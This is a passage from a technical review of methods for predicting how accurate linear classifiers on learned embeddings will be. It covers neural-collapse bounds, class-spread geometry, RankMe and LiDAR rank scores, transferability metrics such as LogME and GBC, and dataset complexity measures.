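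In *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026) reduced the bound's leading constant from 14 to 4 and proved that no bound based on the directional variance alone can have a smaller one. The proof uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount if only its variance is known. A distribution with two possible values reaches this limit, so ruling out such distributions requires a further assumption about the data.

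On two-class tasks with several pretrained image networks, the new bound fell below 50% at moderate numbers of examples, while the earlier one stayed above it. The team reports that the new bound closely tracks the measured error, but it is only an upper limit. For a directional variance of 1/16, it gives an error of at most 25% with unlimited examples, whereas the formula for Gaussian classes gives 2.3%. The bound also adds up the possible errors over all rival classes, so with 100 classes and an average directional variance of 1/32, it exceeds 1,200% and gives no information about accuracy.

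The experiments are more informative about why embeddings work. Luthra and colleagues trained networks on a subset of ImageNet with four self-supervised methods, which use no labels. Directional variance started between 1/2 and 2 and fell to between 1/32 and 1/8 during training. Total normalised variance fell only modestly, and in some cases rose for a time. Judged by total variance alone, these networks would seem to have learned little about the classes.

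The total variance is large partly because the same inputs can be labelled in many ways. In pictures of coloured shapes, differences in shape count as within-class variance when the task is to name the colour. The same paper proves that if two balanced labellings are independent and both have small directional variance, the line joining the class means of one must be nearly perpendicular to the line joining the class means of the other. On synthetic images that varied in colour, background, shape and size, training without labels produced nearly perpendicular lines, so variance that was useful for one task was almost harmless for the others.

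### What happens when the spread is rotated

With many classes, predicting accuracy means predicting how often at least one wrong class scores higher than the correct one. Avidan and colleagues studied a classifier that scales each class mean to length one, then scores an example by its dot product with each mean. This is a nearest-mean rule that measures closeness by angle. They leave each example out of its own class mean when classifying it.

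Their starting point is a model with no structure, in which the class means point in random directions and each class spreads equally in all directions. Let d be the number of features, C the number of classes and R the radius, which is the typical distance of an example from its class mean divided by the length of that mean. In high dimensions,

accuracy = average over z of [ Φ( (√d + R·z) / √(R² + 1) ) ]^(C−1)

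where z is a random number from the standard bell curve. The true class's score is √d + R·z, and each rival's score averages zero with variance R² + 1. Φ gives the probability of beating one rival, and the power C − 1 gives the probability of beating all of them.

For the 1,000 ImageNet classes in the largest DINOv3 network, which has 4,096 features, this formula predicts errors only when the radius R approaches 20. The measured radii range from 0.4 to 4.3, so the formula misses the errors of a classifier that is 85.5% accurate. Radius also does not explain which classes are hard. Among 89 classes with radii between 1.2 and 1.3, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%, whereas the model predicts differences of only a few percentage points.

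To find the cause, the team subtracted each class's mean from its examples, applied the same random rotation to all the deviations in that class, and added the mean back. This changes only the directions in which each class spreads, leaving the class means, the radii and the distances between examples of the same class unchanged. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%.

In the original embeddings, examples tend to deviate towards the means of particular other classes. A random rotation spreads these deviations over thousands of directions, so very little of each deviation points towards any one other class. Rotation had the same effect in other networks for images, sound and language. Accuracy after rotation was at least 99.9% in all 12 networks for which the team lists the result. The rotation can't be used to build a better classifier, because choosing the right rotation requires knowing the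 example's class.

Two follow-up experiments support this explanation. The first enlarged the radii of the rotated classes until errors appeared. Accuracy fell as the structureless formula predicts, and the predictions were typically off by 3.5 percentage points. The second also rotated each class as a whole around the origin, which destroys any relation between the class means. This made almost no further difference, so the arrangement of the means was not an important cause of errors.

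With the radii enlarged but no rotation, accuracy settled at 39%, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Part of the spread therefore helps the classifier. In 93% of the classes, examples vary more along their own class mean than along any other class's. These classes averaged 87.4% accuracy, compared with 60.1% for the rest.

### A formula with a few rivals per class

Most of the 1,000 classes do not compete for a given image. Avidan and colleagues ranked each class's rivals by how much the class's examples vary along the rival's mean. In the DINOv3 network, limiting the choice to the true class and its top six rivals gave an accuracy within 3 percentage points of the full 1,000-class accuracy, and using 37 rivals brought it within 1 point. For the average class, one rival was the strongest competitor for more than half of the images.

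The rivals are often easy to interpret. A leopard's rivals include the snow leopard, the jaguar and the cheetah. Other rivals are objects that appear in the same photographs, such as a plate for a king crab or a stage for a flute. Ranking rivals by how close their means are was less effective than ranking them by variance. Across 36 networks, coming within 1 point took a median of 87 rivals with the first ranking and 54 with the second.

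The accuracy formula uses 20 rivals per class. For each class it needs the radius R and the following measurements:

- σ₀² is the share of the within-class variance along the class's own mean.
- σⱼ² is the share along the mean of rival j.
- gⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two means, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
- ρⱼ is the correlation between an example's deviations along the two means.

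After division by the length of the class mean, the true class's score is 1 + R·σ₀·z, where z is again a standard Gaussian number. The score of rival j is Gaussian with mean gⱼ and standard deviation R·σⱼ. For a given z, the probability that the true class beats rival j is

pⱼ(z) = Φ( (1 − gⱼ + R·(σ₀ − ρⱼσⱼ)·z) / (R·σⱼ·√(1 − ρⱼ²)) )

The theory assumes that the rivals' scores are independent given z. The probability of beating all 20 is then the product of the pⱼ(z), and the accuracy on the class is the average of this product over z.

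With only one rival, the average simplifies to a form like the two-class formula, the gap between the scores divided by the standard deviation of their difference:

accuracy = Φ( (1 − g) / (R·√(σ₀² + σ² − 2ρσ₀σ)) )

For the DINOv3 network, the average radius is 1.50. For each class's strongest rival, the averages are σ₀ = 0.24, σ = 0.12, g = 0.29 and ρ = 0.04. A class with these average values would beat its strongest rival 96% of the time.

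Without adjustment, the 20-rival formula overestimates accuracy. Across the 36 networks, its average prediction was 73.4%, while the measured average was 67.2%. The Gaussian assumption appears to be the cause. Real deviations along the class means have heavier tails than a Gaussian with the same variance, so extreme values are more common, and these cause most of the errors.

Avidan and colleagues correct for this by multiplying every radius in a network by one factor, λ, chosen to bring the predicted accuracies as close as possible to the measured ones. For the DINOv3 network, λ is 1.32, which lowers the predicted accuracy in the example from 96% to 91%. Fitting λ brings the average prediction across networks to 67.7%, but the agreement between predicted and measured accuracies no longer tests the theory, because λ was fitted to the measured accuracies.

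Comparing accuracy across classes is a better test, since one number cannot fit the differences between 1,000 classes. The Pearson correlation between predicted and measured class accuracy was 0.951 for DINOv3 on ImageNet and 0.955 for Qwen3-32B, a large language model predicting the next word in simple children's stories from 320 options. The typical error was 4.3 percentage points for DINOv3 and 6.7 for Qwen3-32B. All 36 networks had correlations above 0.93.

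The fitted λ was larger in networks with heavier tails (correlation 0.90), which supports the explanation of why the theory needs correcting. It also suggests that one could estimate λ from the embeddings alone, which would make the formula a real prediction of overall accuracy, but the reported results use the fitted values.

Even then, the formula would save no work, because running the class-mean classifier on the same labelled embeddings is easy. Its benefit is that it explains accuracy with about 60 numbers per class, each with a geometric meaning, instead of hundreds or thousands of examples. Leaving out the correlations ρⱼ simplifies the formula but raises the typical error on image networks from 4.7 to 8.4 percentage points. Adding the correlations between rivals to the full formula requires 190 more numbers per class and lowers the error only from 4.7 to 4.2 points.

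The same measurements help explain why larger networks are more accurate. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 41% to 57%. The average radius also grew, from 1.98 to 2.20, so a prediction based on total spread would have been for accuracy to fall. But the standard deviation along the strongest rival's mean fell from 0.24 to 0.18 of the radius.

### From class means to a trained classifier

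The theory predicts the accuracy of a classifier built from class means, not a trained linear probe. To see how closely the two accuracies match, Avidan and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximizes the margin between classes, on 90% of the data. They computed the class means from the same 90% and tested both classifiers on the rest.

| Type of network | Theory and class-mean classifier, r | Class-mean and trained classifier, r | Advantage of the trained classifier |
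|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.95 | 0.87 | 4.7 points |
| Sound | 0.95 | 0.82 | 8.8 points |
| Language, next word | 0.95 | 0.76 | 6.3 points |
| Language, masked word | 0.94 | 0.58 | 12.1 points |

The correlations compare accuracies class by class, averaged over the networks of each type. In the masked-word task, the network fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides.

For image networks, the class-mean classifier is a reasonable substitute for a trained linear classifier. Their accuracies were within a percentage point for two of the 15 networks and 10 points apart for the smallest DINOv3 model. Luthra and colleagues found similar gaps in networks trained without labels, using 100 examples per class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, the class-mean classifier reached 85.3% and the trained linear classifier 86.3%. On the 100-class version, the accuracies were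 57.3% and 61.7%.

The theory does not account for a trained classifier's ability to give less weight to directions in which the classes spread widely, as Fisher's discriminant does, whereas the class-mean classifier always uses the means. Some of the spread towards rival classes may therefore cause fewer errors in a trained classifier. For the largest DINOv3 network, the correlation between the two classifiers was 0.84. If their differences are unrelated to the theory's errors, the theory's correlation with the trained classifier would be about 0.80, not 0.95. For masked-word networks, the same calculation gives about 0.55, and Avidan and colleagues leave open what structure the trained classifier uses there.

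## Can one score rank embeddings before a classifier is trained?

The formulas in the previous section predict an accuracy and need labelled examples. Often a ranking is enough, for example when someone has twenty versions of a network and only wants to know which one has the best embeddings for a linear probe. Several scores can rank embeddings, some without labels. They can work well for comparing versions of one network trained by the same method, but are much less reliable for choosing among different networks.

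### Counting the directions that embeddings use

Self-supervised training can produce a network whose embeddings vary in only a few directions, a failure known as dimensional collapse. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, proposed a score that measures how many directions a network really uses. Computing it takes four steps:

1. Run a sample of images through the network and stack the output vectors as the rows of a table. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images.
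2. Compute the table's singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of their main directions.
3. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, so that the resulting shares p₁, p₂, … add up to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are equal, and take its exponential.

As a formula,

RankMe = exp( −Σ pₖ ln pₖ )

If four directions each have a share of one quarter, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.386, and RankMe, its exponential, is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.168 and RankMe is about 1.2. The ordinary rank, which counts the singular values above zero, is 4 in both cases. RankMe is a form of effective rank, in which directions with very little variation add little to the score.

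A link between rank and accuracy is plausible because a linear classifier's scores cannot vary in more directions than the embeddings do. If the embeddings vary in only ten directions, the scores for 1,000 classes also vary in at most ten. Garrido and colleagues combine this with a 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover, which shows that randomly labelled points are more likely to be linearly separable when their rank is higher. They conclude that the best possible training accuracy increases with rank until the rank exceeds the number of classes. But this argument is about training accuracy and ordinary rank, so the link between RankMe and test accuracy has to be established by experiment.

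For those experiments, the team trained 110 networks on ImageNet with five self-supervised methods and a range of training settings, then fitted linear probes on 11 datasets. Within a method, networks with a higher RankMe generally had higher probe accuracy. The team shows this in plots but gives no correlation coefficient for it. The Pearson r above 0.99 in the paper measures the agreement between effective ranks computed on different datasets.

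They also used RankMe to choose training settings, varying one at a time and keeping the run with the highest score. On ImageNet, the chosen run's probe accuracy was on average within half a percentage point of the best run's, and the largest gap was 1.4 points. This is useful when no labels are available, although earlier researchers had used labels to tune the settings that were not varied.

Garrido and colleagues advise comparing only runs of the same method, because other things besides rank affect accuracy. Even within a method, they describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for high accuracy. On a dataset of car models, for example, the best networks trained with VICReg did not have the highest rank. These methods train a few extra layers, called the projector, and discard them afterwards. RankMe measures the projector's output, but the probe uses the embeddings from the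 layer before the projector.

### Dividing useful spread by noise

Spread alone does not make embeddings useful. Multiplying one feature by 100 changes the effective rank, but a linear classifier without regularisation can cancel the change by dividing that feature's weight by 100. Some self-supervised methods explicitly reward spread to prevent collapse, which can raise the rank without making the embeddings more informative.

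Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, therefore replaced total variance with a ratio like the one in Fisher's discriminant. Fisher's method needs classes, and here there are no labels, so they treat every image as a class of its own. The examples of that class are altered copies of the image, such as crops or partly masked versions, which the training method already produces. Let Σ_b be the covariance of the image means and Σ_w the covariance of the copies around their own image's mean, with a small constant added to its variances. LiDAR combines them as

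Σ_LiDAR = Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2)

Each eigenvalue of this matrix is the ratio of between-image to within-image variance along one direction that distinguishes images. LiDAR applies the last two steps of RankMe to these ratios instead of to the singular values.

Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated features, each with mean zero and total variance 10. In the first, 9 of the 10 comes from differences between images and 1 from differences between altered versions of the same image. In the second, these amounts are swapped. The two singular values are equal, so RankMe is 2. The second feature mostly reflects how an image was altered, so its ratio of between-image to within-image variance is 1/9, compared with 9 for the first feature, and LiDAR is only 1.07.

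The table shows Kendall's tau between each score and ImageNet probe accuracy. Thilak and colleagues also computed RankMe on altered images instead of the originals, which raised its tau in every case shown.

| Training method and comparison | RankMe | RankMe, altered images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, one setting varied at a time | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, all settings varied at random | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
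| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, end of training | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

LiDAR ranks the networks much better than RankMe in four of the five rows. In the remaining row, which covers 20 networks trained with random settings, the two are level, except on altered images, where LiDAR is slightly worse. Random settings probably produce some very poor networks, which are easy to rank last.

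Even when a score has a high tau, the network with the highest score can be much less accurate than the best one. RankMe and LiDAR both had a tau above 0.8 across those 20 networks, but the network with the highest RankMe reached 53.4% accuracy and the one with the highest LiDAR reached 61.2%, compared with 69.0% for the most accurate network.

Thilak and colleagues also report that LiDAR sometimes correlated negatively with probe accuracy, particularly for VICReg with a high-dimensional projector. VICReg's good result in the table comes from measuring the embeddings instead of the projector's output. The right layer to measure therefore depends on the training method, and finding it requires some labelled results.

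### Effective rank in language models

Researchers have also linked effective rank to the performance of language models. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested this link in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 small models with 4 to 75 million parameters, varying the batch size, learning rate and amount of text. They mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which converts a model's final internal vector into a score for every word or word fragment. They measured performance by the loss, which is lower for a better model.

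The best models often had a high effective rank, but many poor ones did too. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of its maximum. Larger training batches consistently raised the rank but did not reliably improve the model. Weaker weight decay lowered the rank and had no consistent effect on performance. When one training setting affects both rank and loss, the two can be correlated even if neither influences the other.

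This is only indirect evidence about RankMe, because it concerns a weight matrix and the loss on text instead of image embeddings and probe accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues also analyzed the vectors from the final layer, but the geometry of these vectors changed little with the training settings and did not explain the differences in performance. The result matters for RankMe because RankMe is recommended for comparing runs that differ only in their training settings. If a setting can change the rank without changing the quality of the embeddings, the run with the highest rank may not have the best embeddings. The team recommends using such measures together with tests on actual tasks to understand training, and not to select models.

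### Scores that use the target labels

Transferability estimation uses labelled examples of the new task to score how well embeddings separate its classes. It is usually used to choose a pretrained network for fine-tuning, which updates all of the network's weights by training it further on the new task. Fine-tuning takes more compute than training a linear probe, so a score that avoids it saves more, but fine-tuning also changes the embeddings on which the score is based.

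The H-score compares the between-class covariance with the total covariance. With a single feature, it is the between-class share of the variance. For the two small classes at the start of this report, that share is 9/9.67, or 0.93, and stretching the classes lowers it to 0.46. With many features, the calculation uses the inverse of the total covariance so that redundant features do not count twice. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* that this inverse makes the H-score unreliable when features far outnumber examples. The same problem reduced the accuracy of Fisher's discriminant.

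LogME, by You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, asks how probable the labels are under a linear model of the embeddings. It averages this probability over all possible weights:

p(labels | embeddings) = ∫ p(w) · p(labels | embeddings, w) dw

Here p(w) is a bell curve that favours small weights. The score is the logarithm of the average, maximised over the width of that curve and the noise level. Adding features, even useless ones, never worsens the fit of the best single set of weights. The average avoids this bias towards more features because it is high only if a good share of the plausible weights fit the labels.

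Pándy, Agostinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability*, model each class as a Gaussian and add up the overlaps between all pairs of classes. The negative of this sum is their score, the Gaussian Bhattacharyya coefficient (GBC). If two classes share a covariance, their overlap is exp(−Δ²/8), where Δ is again the Mahalanobis distance between the means. For Δ = 2 the overlap is 0.61. If the two classes are equally common, half the overlap is an upper limit on the best classifier's error. Here the limit is 30% and the actual error is 16%.

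GBC is linked to classification error in this way only when the network stays frozen and the classes are Gaussian. In practice, Pándy and colleagues reduce the embeddings to 64 dimensions and assume that each class spreads equally in all directions, because this worked best in their tests. Assuming equal spread discards the direction of the spread, which made most of the difference to a class-mean classifier in the previous section.

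### How well do these scores choose a network?

Two teams tested the three scores on networks pretrained on ImageNet and got contradictory results. Both used a weighted Kendall's tau, in which pairs that include the most accurate networks count more.

| Score | Test by Pándy and colleagues | Test by Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LogME | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| H-score | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| GBC | 0.47 | 0.01 |
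| Fixed ranking | Not tested | 0.91 |

Pándy and colleagues compared nine networks on eight datasets, and their own score, GBC, performed best. In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) used the 11 networks and several of the datasets on which most such scores had been tested, and GBC did no better than chance.

The last row of the table shows a single order of the 11 networks, based mainly on size, that Singh and colleagues used for every dataset. It did at least as well as every score on every dataset. A score could therefore do well on this benchmark by detecting large networks and ignoring the target data. The result is not evidence that size alone would predict accuracy on other networks, because Singh and colleagues already knew which networks usually did best when they chose the order.

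When the larger versions of each design were removed, leaving seven networks from different families, every score fell below 0.6 on most datasets. The size of a difference in scores was also a poor guide to the difference in accuracy. On pictures of pets, a LogME gap of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy gap of 2.5 percentage points or only 0.5.

How well a score ranks networks also depends on the data they were pretrained on. Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025), in *Benchmarking Transferability*, found that the weighted tau of a newer score, ETran, averaged 0.56 for networks pretrained on ImageNet and 0.14 for networks pretrained on CIFAR-100.

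In medical imaging, the choice of examples can greatly change how a score ranks networks. Claßen and colleagues tested seven scores, including LogME and the H-score, on eight medical datasets with twelve candidate networks each. They drew 5% of a breast ultrasound dataset, about 27 images, five times. LogME ranked a network pretrained on blood cells first on four of the draws and last on the fifth. Even with all the training data, the scores agreed poorly with the order after fine-tuning. Some of this disagreement arose because the order after fine-tuning also changed with the data. The blood-cell network came third, sixth or tenth, depending on the sample.

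*Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) reports a Kendall's tau of about 0.83 for LogME on two collections of surgical video, while the H-score's tau was −0.20 on one and 0.37 on the other. A score can work well for a particular task and set of networks, but that is weak evidence that it will work for others.

If the network will stay frozen, it makes more sense to train the linear probe and measure its accuracy than to compute a score, because the scores save so little time. Pándy and colleagues needed 6 to 12 seconds to compute each of the three scores on CIFAR-100, even after the embeddings were extracted.

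### Geometric markers of transfer to new classes

A harder problem is to predict how well embeddings will work for classes that nobody has collected yet. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for signs of this in the embeddings of a network's original training classes. Their main measures come from a thought experiment in which the embeddings are projected onto fewer and fewer random dimensions. The critical number N is the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear classifier can still separate the classes at least half the time:

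N = P · D / ( Ψ · (1 + 1/R²) )

P is the number of classes. The effective dimension D measures how many directions each class varies in, and the effective radius R measures how widely it spreads relative to its centre. Both give more weight to the examples that matter most for separating the classes. The utility Ψ ranges from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has compressed its classes more than is needed to separate them.

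Chou and colleagues first trained networks of several designs on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with many combinations of training settings. All the networks were 88% to 95% accurate on test images, but linear probes trained on their embeddings to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100 varied much more in accuracy. Probe accuracy was only weakly related to CIFAR-10 accuracy, but it was strongly and positively related to effective dimension, utility and the participation ratio, which is the simpler measure of dimension in the previous section's few-shot formula.

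The formula shows that a lower dimension makes the original classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues suggest, however, that a network that compresses these classes too much has kept only the few features it needed for them and lost others that would distinguish new classes. They note that this explanation still needs a firmer theoretical basis. The rule that a higher dimension predicts better transfer can only be used to compare trained networks of similar accuracy, because untrained networks have a very high dimension and transfer poorly.

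They then applied the rule to 20 network designs from a public library, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. For each design, they measured dimension and utility on ImageNet and predicted that the weights with higher values of both would transfer better. They checked this with linear probes on nine other datasets, which covered pets, flowers, food, wildlife, places, cars, textures, aircraft and skin conditions.

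The two markers agreed for 14 designs, and the prediction was right in 92 of the resulting 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, but that figure appears to cover all 180 comparisons, including those for the six designs on which the markers did not agree. Based on the published accuracies, that method was right in 32% of the same 126 comparisons, so the gap is larger when both methods are tested on the same cases.

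Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%, which makes the markers' 73% less impressive. The markers favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 designs, so their advantage over this simple rule comes from the one remaining design, WideResNet. For the largest vision transformer, the markers were right on only one of the nine datasets. The experiment is good evidence that ImageNet accuracy can be a poor guide to transfer, but weaker evidence that these markers can choose between networks when neither training recipe is generally better.

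The result is also specific to new classes. When Chou and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 classes and corrupted the images with noise or pixelation, ordinary test accuracy was usually the best predictor.

### What a correct prediction would tell us about the embeddings

Besides predicting probe accuracy, a researcher may want to know whether a network has organised its embeddings around a property, such as the position of an object. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* argues that probe accuracy is not enough to determine this, because a probe can predict a property accurately even when most of the variation in the embeddings is unrelated to it.

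One way to tell the difference is to reverse the prediction and predict the whole embedding from the property. The r² of this reverse prediction is the share of the embedding's variance that the property explains in a straight-line fit. In a simulation with two hidden variables, probes were almost perfect on both a trained network and a random one, but the reverse r² was 0.99 for the trained network and about 0.2 for the random one.

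The same test on DINOv3 used drawn scenes with 12 known positions of people and animals. Linear probes recovered the positions with an average r² of 0.88, but in reverse the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the embeddings. They could not have explained all of it, since 12 numbers cannot explain every direction of a large embedding. In one of the two drawing styles, no 12 variables could have explained more than 61%, and the positions explained 21%.

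Training had still made a difference. In an untrained copy of the network, the positions explained only 2% of the variance, and probes reached an r² of at most 0.66, even with well-chosen regularisation. Comparing a probe with one on an untrained network therefore adds information beyond the probe's accuracy. The reverse test can also mislead, because a property that the network represents faithfully along a curve would get a low score.

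The two measures can rank networks in opposite orders. Between the smallest and the largest DINOv3 model tested, the probe's r² rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while the share of variance explained by the positions fell from 26% to 17%. A score that correctly ranked these two models by probe performance would therefore be wrong about which model's embeddings are organised more around position.

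## Which properties of a dataset make it hard to classify?

Researchers have proposed many dataset statistics, called complexity measures, to explain why a classifier does well on some datasets and badly on others. Datasets are harder to classify when their classes overlap, the boundary between classes is irregular, there are few examples for the number of features, or there are many classes. Predicting accuracy from these measures has been less successful, and the best results have come from measures that involve training a small classifier.

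Tin Kam Ho and Mitra Basu, who started this line of work in 2002, traced difficulty to three causes. The classes may be ambiguous, so that even the best possible classifier makes mistakes; the examples may be too sparse to show where the boundary runs; or the boundary may be complicated. In *How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018), Lorena, Garcia, Ho and colleagues collect 22 measures and rescale them so that a higher value always means a harder dataset.

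| Family | Measures | Fit a classifier | Cost grows with the square of the number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of features | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear separability | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Neighbourhoods | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Networks of similar examples | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Size and dimension | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Class imbalance | 2 | 0 | 0 |

### Four measures on a toy dataset

The best-known measure of feature overlap is Fisher's discriminant ratio. For a single feature it is

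r = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ (x − μ_c)²

The numerator sums the squared distance of each class mean μ_c from the overall mean μ, multiplied by the class size n_c. The denominator sums the squared distance of each example from its class mean. This is the ratio of variances from the start of this report. It is 54/4 = 13.5 for the tight classes (1, 2, 3 and 7, 8, 9) and 54/64 = 0.84 for the stretched ones (−2, 2, 6 and 4, 8, 12).

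The measure for the whole dataset is 1/(1 + r), using the feature with the largest r. It is 0.07 for the tight classes and 0.54 for the stretched ones. Adding a useless second feature doesn't change this measure, but it did lower the ratio of summed variances from 13.5 to 0.79.

Measuring one feature at a time misses information that only appears when features are combined. In the earlier two-feature example, a correlation of 0.8 raised the best accuracy from 84% to 95%, but the single-feature measure is 0.5 in both cases. A directional version first combines the features using Fisher's linear discriminant. Its ratio is Δ², the squared Mahalanobis distance between the class means, so the measure is 1/(1 + Δ²), which falls from 0.20 to 0.08 in the example. For two equally common Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the directional measure determines the best possible accuracy exactly,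 because Δ does.

A simple neighbourhood measure is the share of examples whose nearest neighbour belongs to another class. In the stretched dataset, the classes lie along the line in the order A, A, B, A, B, B. The nearest neighbour of each of the four middle examples is from the other class, so the measure is 4/6. A cut halfway between the class means misclassifies only two of the six examples. Neighbourhood measures can therefore overstate how hard a dataset is for a linear classifier.

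One measure of linear separability is the error of a linear classifier on its own training examples. For the stretched classes, this error is 2/6 with a cut at 5 but 1/6 with a cut at 7, so it depends on how the classifier is chosen. It is zero for every dataset that a linear classifier can separate, however narrow the gap. Lorena and colleagues point out that sparse data with many features are often separable simply because they are sparse. With one training example per class, the measure would be zero for almost any task.

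The simplest measure of a dataset's size and dimension is the number of features divided by the number of examples. In the earlier Gaussian theory, a trained classifier's accuracy depends on both this ratio and Δ, so the ratio alone can't predict accuracy.

The measures can give conflicting results. If two classes lie on either side of a diagonal boundary, they may overlap heavily on each feature even though a linear classifier can separate them without error. Lorena and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures together, but leave open whether a small core set would be enough across different fields.

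### Measures that train a classifier or compare all pairs

Six of the 22 measures require fitting a classifier. The directional Fisher measure uses a linear discriminant, the three linear separability measures use a support vector machine, and two neighbourhood measures use a nearest-neighbour classifier. The support vector machine's error is already a close guide to a linear classifier's accuracy. It can still be useful, but computing it requires training.

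Measures of local neighbourhoods are often among the best predictors of accuracy. Lorena and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment that used all the measures to predict the accuracy of a neural network, a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine. In one of the regressions, nearest-neighbour error was the most important measure, and the next four also described local neighbourhoods. In gene expression data, a measure of linear separability stood out for predicting the performance of linear classifiers, while overlap and neighbourhood measures stood out for nearest-neighbour classifiers. A measure seems to predict best when it resembles the classifier.

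Another obstacle is the time and memory needed to compute these measures on large datasets. All the neighbourhood and network measures need the distance between every pair of examples. With 1,000 examples there are about 500,000 pairs, and with a million there are about 500 billion, which would take two terabytes to store at four bytes per distance. In the worst case, the number of steps needed for the linear separability measures also grows with the square of the number of examples. Risser-Maroix and Chamand chose other statistics partly because of these computational demands. Computing the measures on a random sample takes much less time and memory, but the result then also varies with the sample.

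### Predicting accuracy on tabular data

An early attempt to predict accuracy itself came from Bensusan and Kalousis (2001), in *Estimating the Predictive Accuracy of a Classifier*. They built a meta-dataset from 65 tabular datasets and predicted the error of eight classifiers, including a linear discriminant, naive Bayes, nearest neighbour and several decision trees. They described each dataset in three ways:

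- statistical and information-theoretic measures of the whole dataset;
- histograms of similar measures computed for each feature;
- the errors of seven very simple classifiers, called landmarkers.

Pfahringer, Bensusan and Giraud-Carrier introduced landmarking in *Meta-Learning by Landmarking Various Learning Algorithms* (2000). One landmarker is a decision tree with a single split. When Bensusan and Kalousis predicted the accuracy of a classifier that was also a landmarker, they left that landmarker out of the dataset's description.

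They made the predictions with Cubist, a program that produces rules with a separate linear formula for each group of datasets, and with a regression that gives more weight to similar datasets. Testing on datasets not used for fitting gave these average errors for the Cubist rules, in percentage points:

| Description of the dataset | Linear discriminant | Range over all eight classifiers |
|---|---|---|
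| None (always guess the mean) | 13.7 | 13.2–15.3 |
| Statistics | 11.8 | 10.3–15.0 |
| Histograms | 14.0 | 12.1–14.9 |
| Landmarkers | 5.4 | 3.2–6.7 |
| Fewer landmarkers | 12.7 | 5.2–12.7 |

The statistics were barely better than guessing the mean, and landmarkers were far better than either kind of description that avoids training. The last row leaves out naive Bayes and nearest neighbour to make the rules easier to read. Leaving them out removed most of the benefit for the linear discriminant, so the good prediction depended on knowing the error of another fairly capable classifier.

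Even these rules are not easy to interpret. One of them covers 34 datasets and estimates the error of naive Bayes as 0.167, plus 0.239 times the error of a one-question tree that uses a random feature, minus 0.18 times the error of a tree that uses the worst feature, plus 0.105 times the error of another landmarker. Other things being equal, the estimated error is lower when the worst feature is less useful, and the reason isn't clear from the rule.

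Landmarkers did worse at ranking the eight classifiers. Using the same order for every dataset gave an average Spearman correlation of 0.33 with the true order, while the similarity-based regression reached 0.44 with statistics and 0.18 with landmarkers. Bensusan and Kalousis suggest that landmarkers mostly show how hard a dataset is in general, so the predicted errors of different classifiers rise and fall together. Nabizadeh Shahre Babak and colleagues found a similar gap 25 years later. Their errors in predicted accuracy were fairly small, but their rankings were poor.

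An alternative is to train the classifier itself on a sample of the data. In *Towards principled learner selection*, Rattray (2013) compared this approach with 57 dataset statistics, including measures of geometric complexity, on 50 datasets and ten classifiers. He concluded that the statistics predicted too poorly and took too long to compute, and that predictions should rely on samples alone. He also cites a test from 2000 in which training on 1,000 examples and testing on another 1,000 was 54 times faster than a full evaluation. This method picked the most accurate of eight classifiers on 22 of 35 datasets.

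*Improving Cross-validation Based Classifier Selection using Meta-Learning* (2013) reports simulations in which combining complexity measures with cross-validation errors led to better choices of classifier than cross-validation alone. Cross-validation trains and tests on several different splits of the data, so this method still requires training.

### A sum of text statistics

In *Evolutionary Data Measures* (2018), Collins, Rozanov and Zhang looked for a way to measure a text dataset's difficulty from its words and labels alone. They collected 27 datasets of texts such as news articles, tweets and reviews, and made 51 more by merging similar datasets and using each text's source as its label. They trained 12 models, from logistic regression to neural networks, on each of the 78 datasets.

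Their target was the macro F1 score, which is unrelated to Fisher's ratio. For each class, precision is the share of the model's assignments to that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's examples that the model assigns to it. The F1 score is 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), and the macro F1 score is its unweighted mean over classes. Unlike accuracy, it stays low if a model never predicts the rare classes.

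The team computed 48 statistics for each dataset and looked for a subset whose sum correlated with the models' scores. They left the sum unweighted so that a user can see which statistic makes a dataset unusually difficult. There are 2⁴⁸ possible subsets, too many to test, so they used a genetic algorithm. It starts from single statistics and repeatedly combines pairs of subsets, favouring those whose sums correlate well with the scores of all the models. It occasionally adds or drops a statistic at random, and stops after 15 rounds without improvement.

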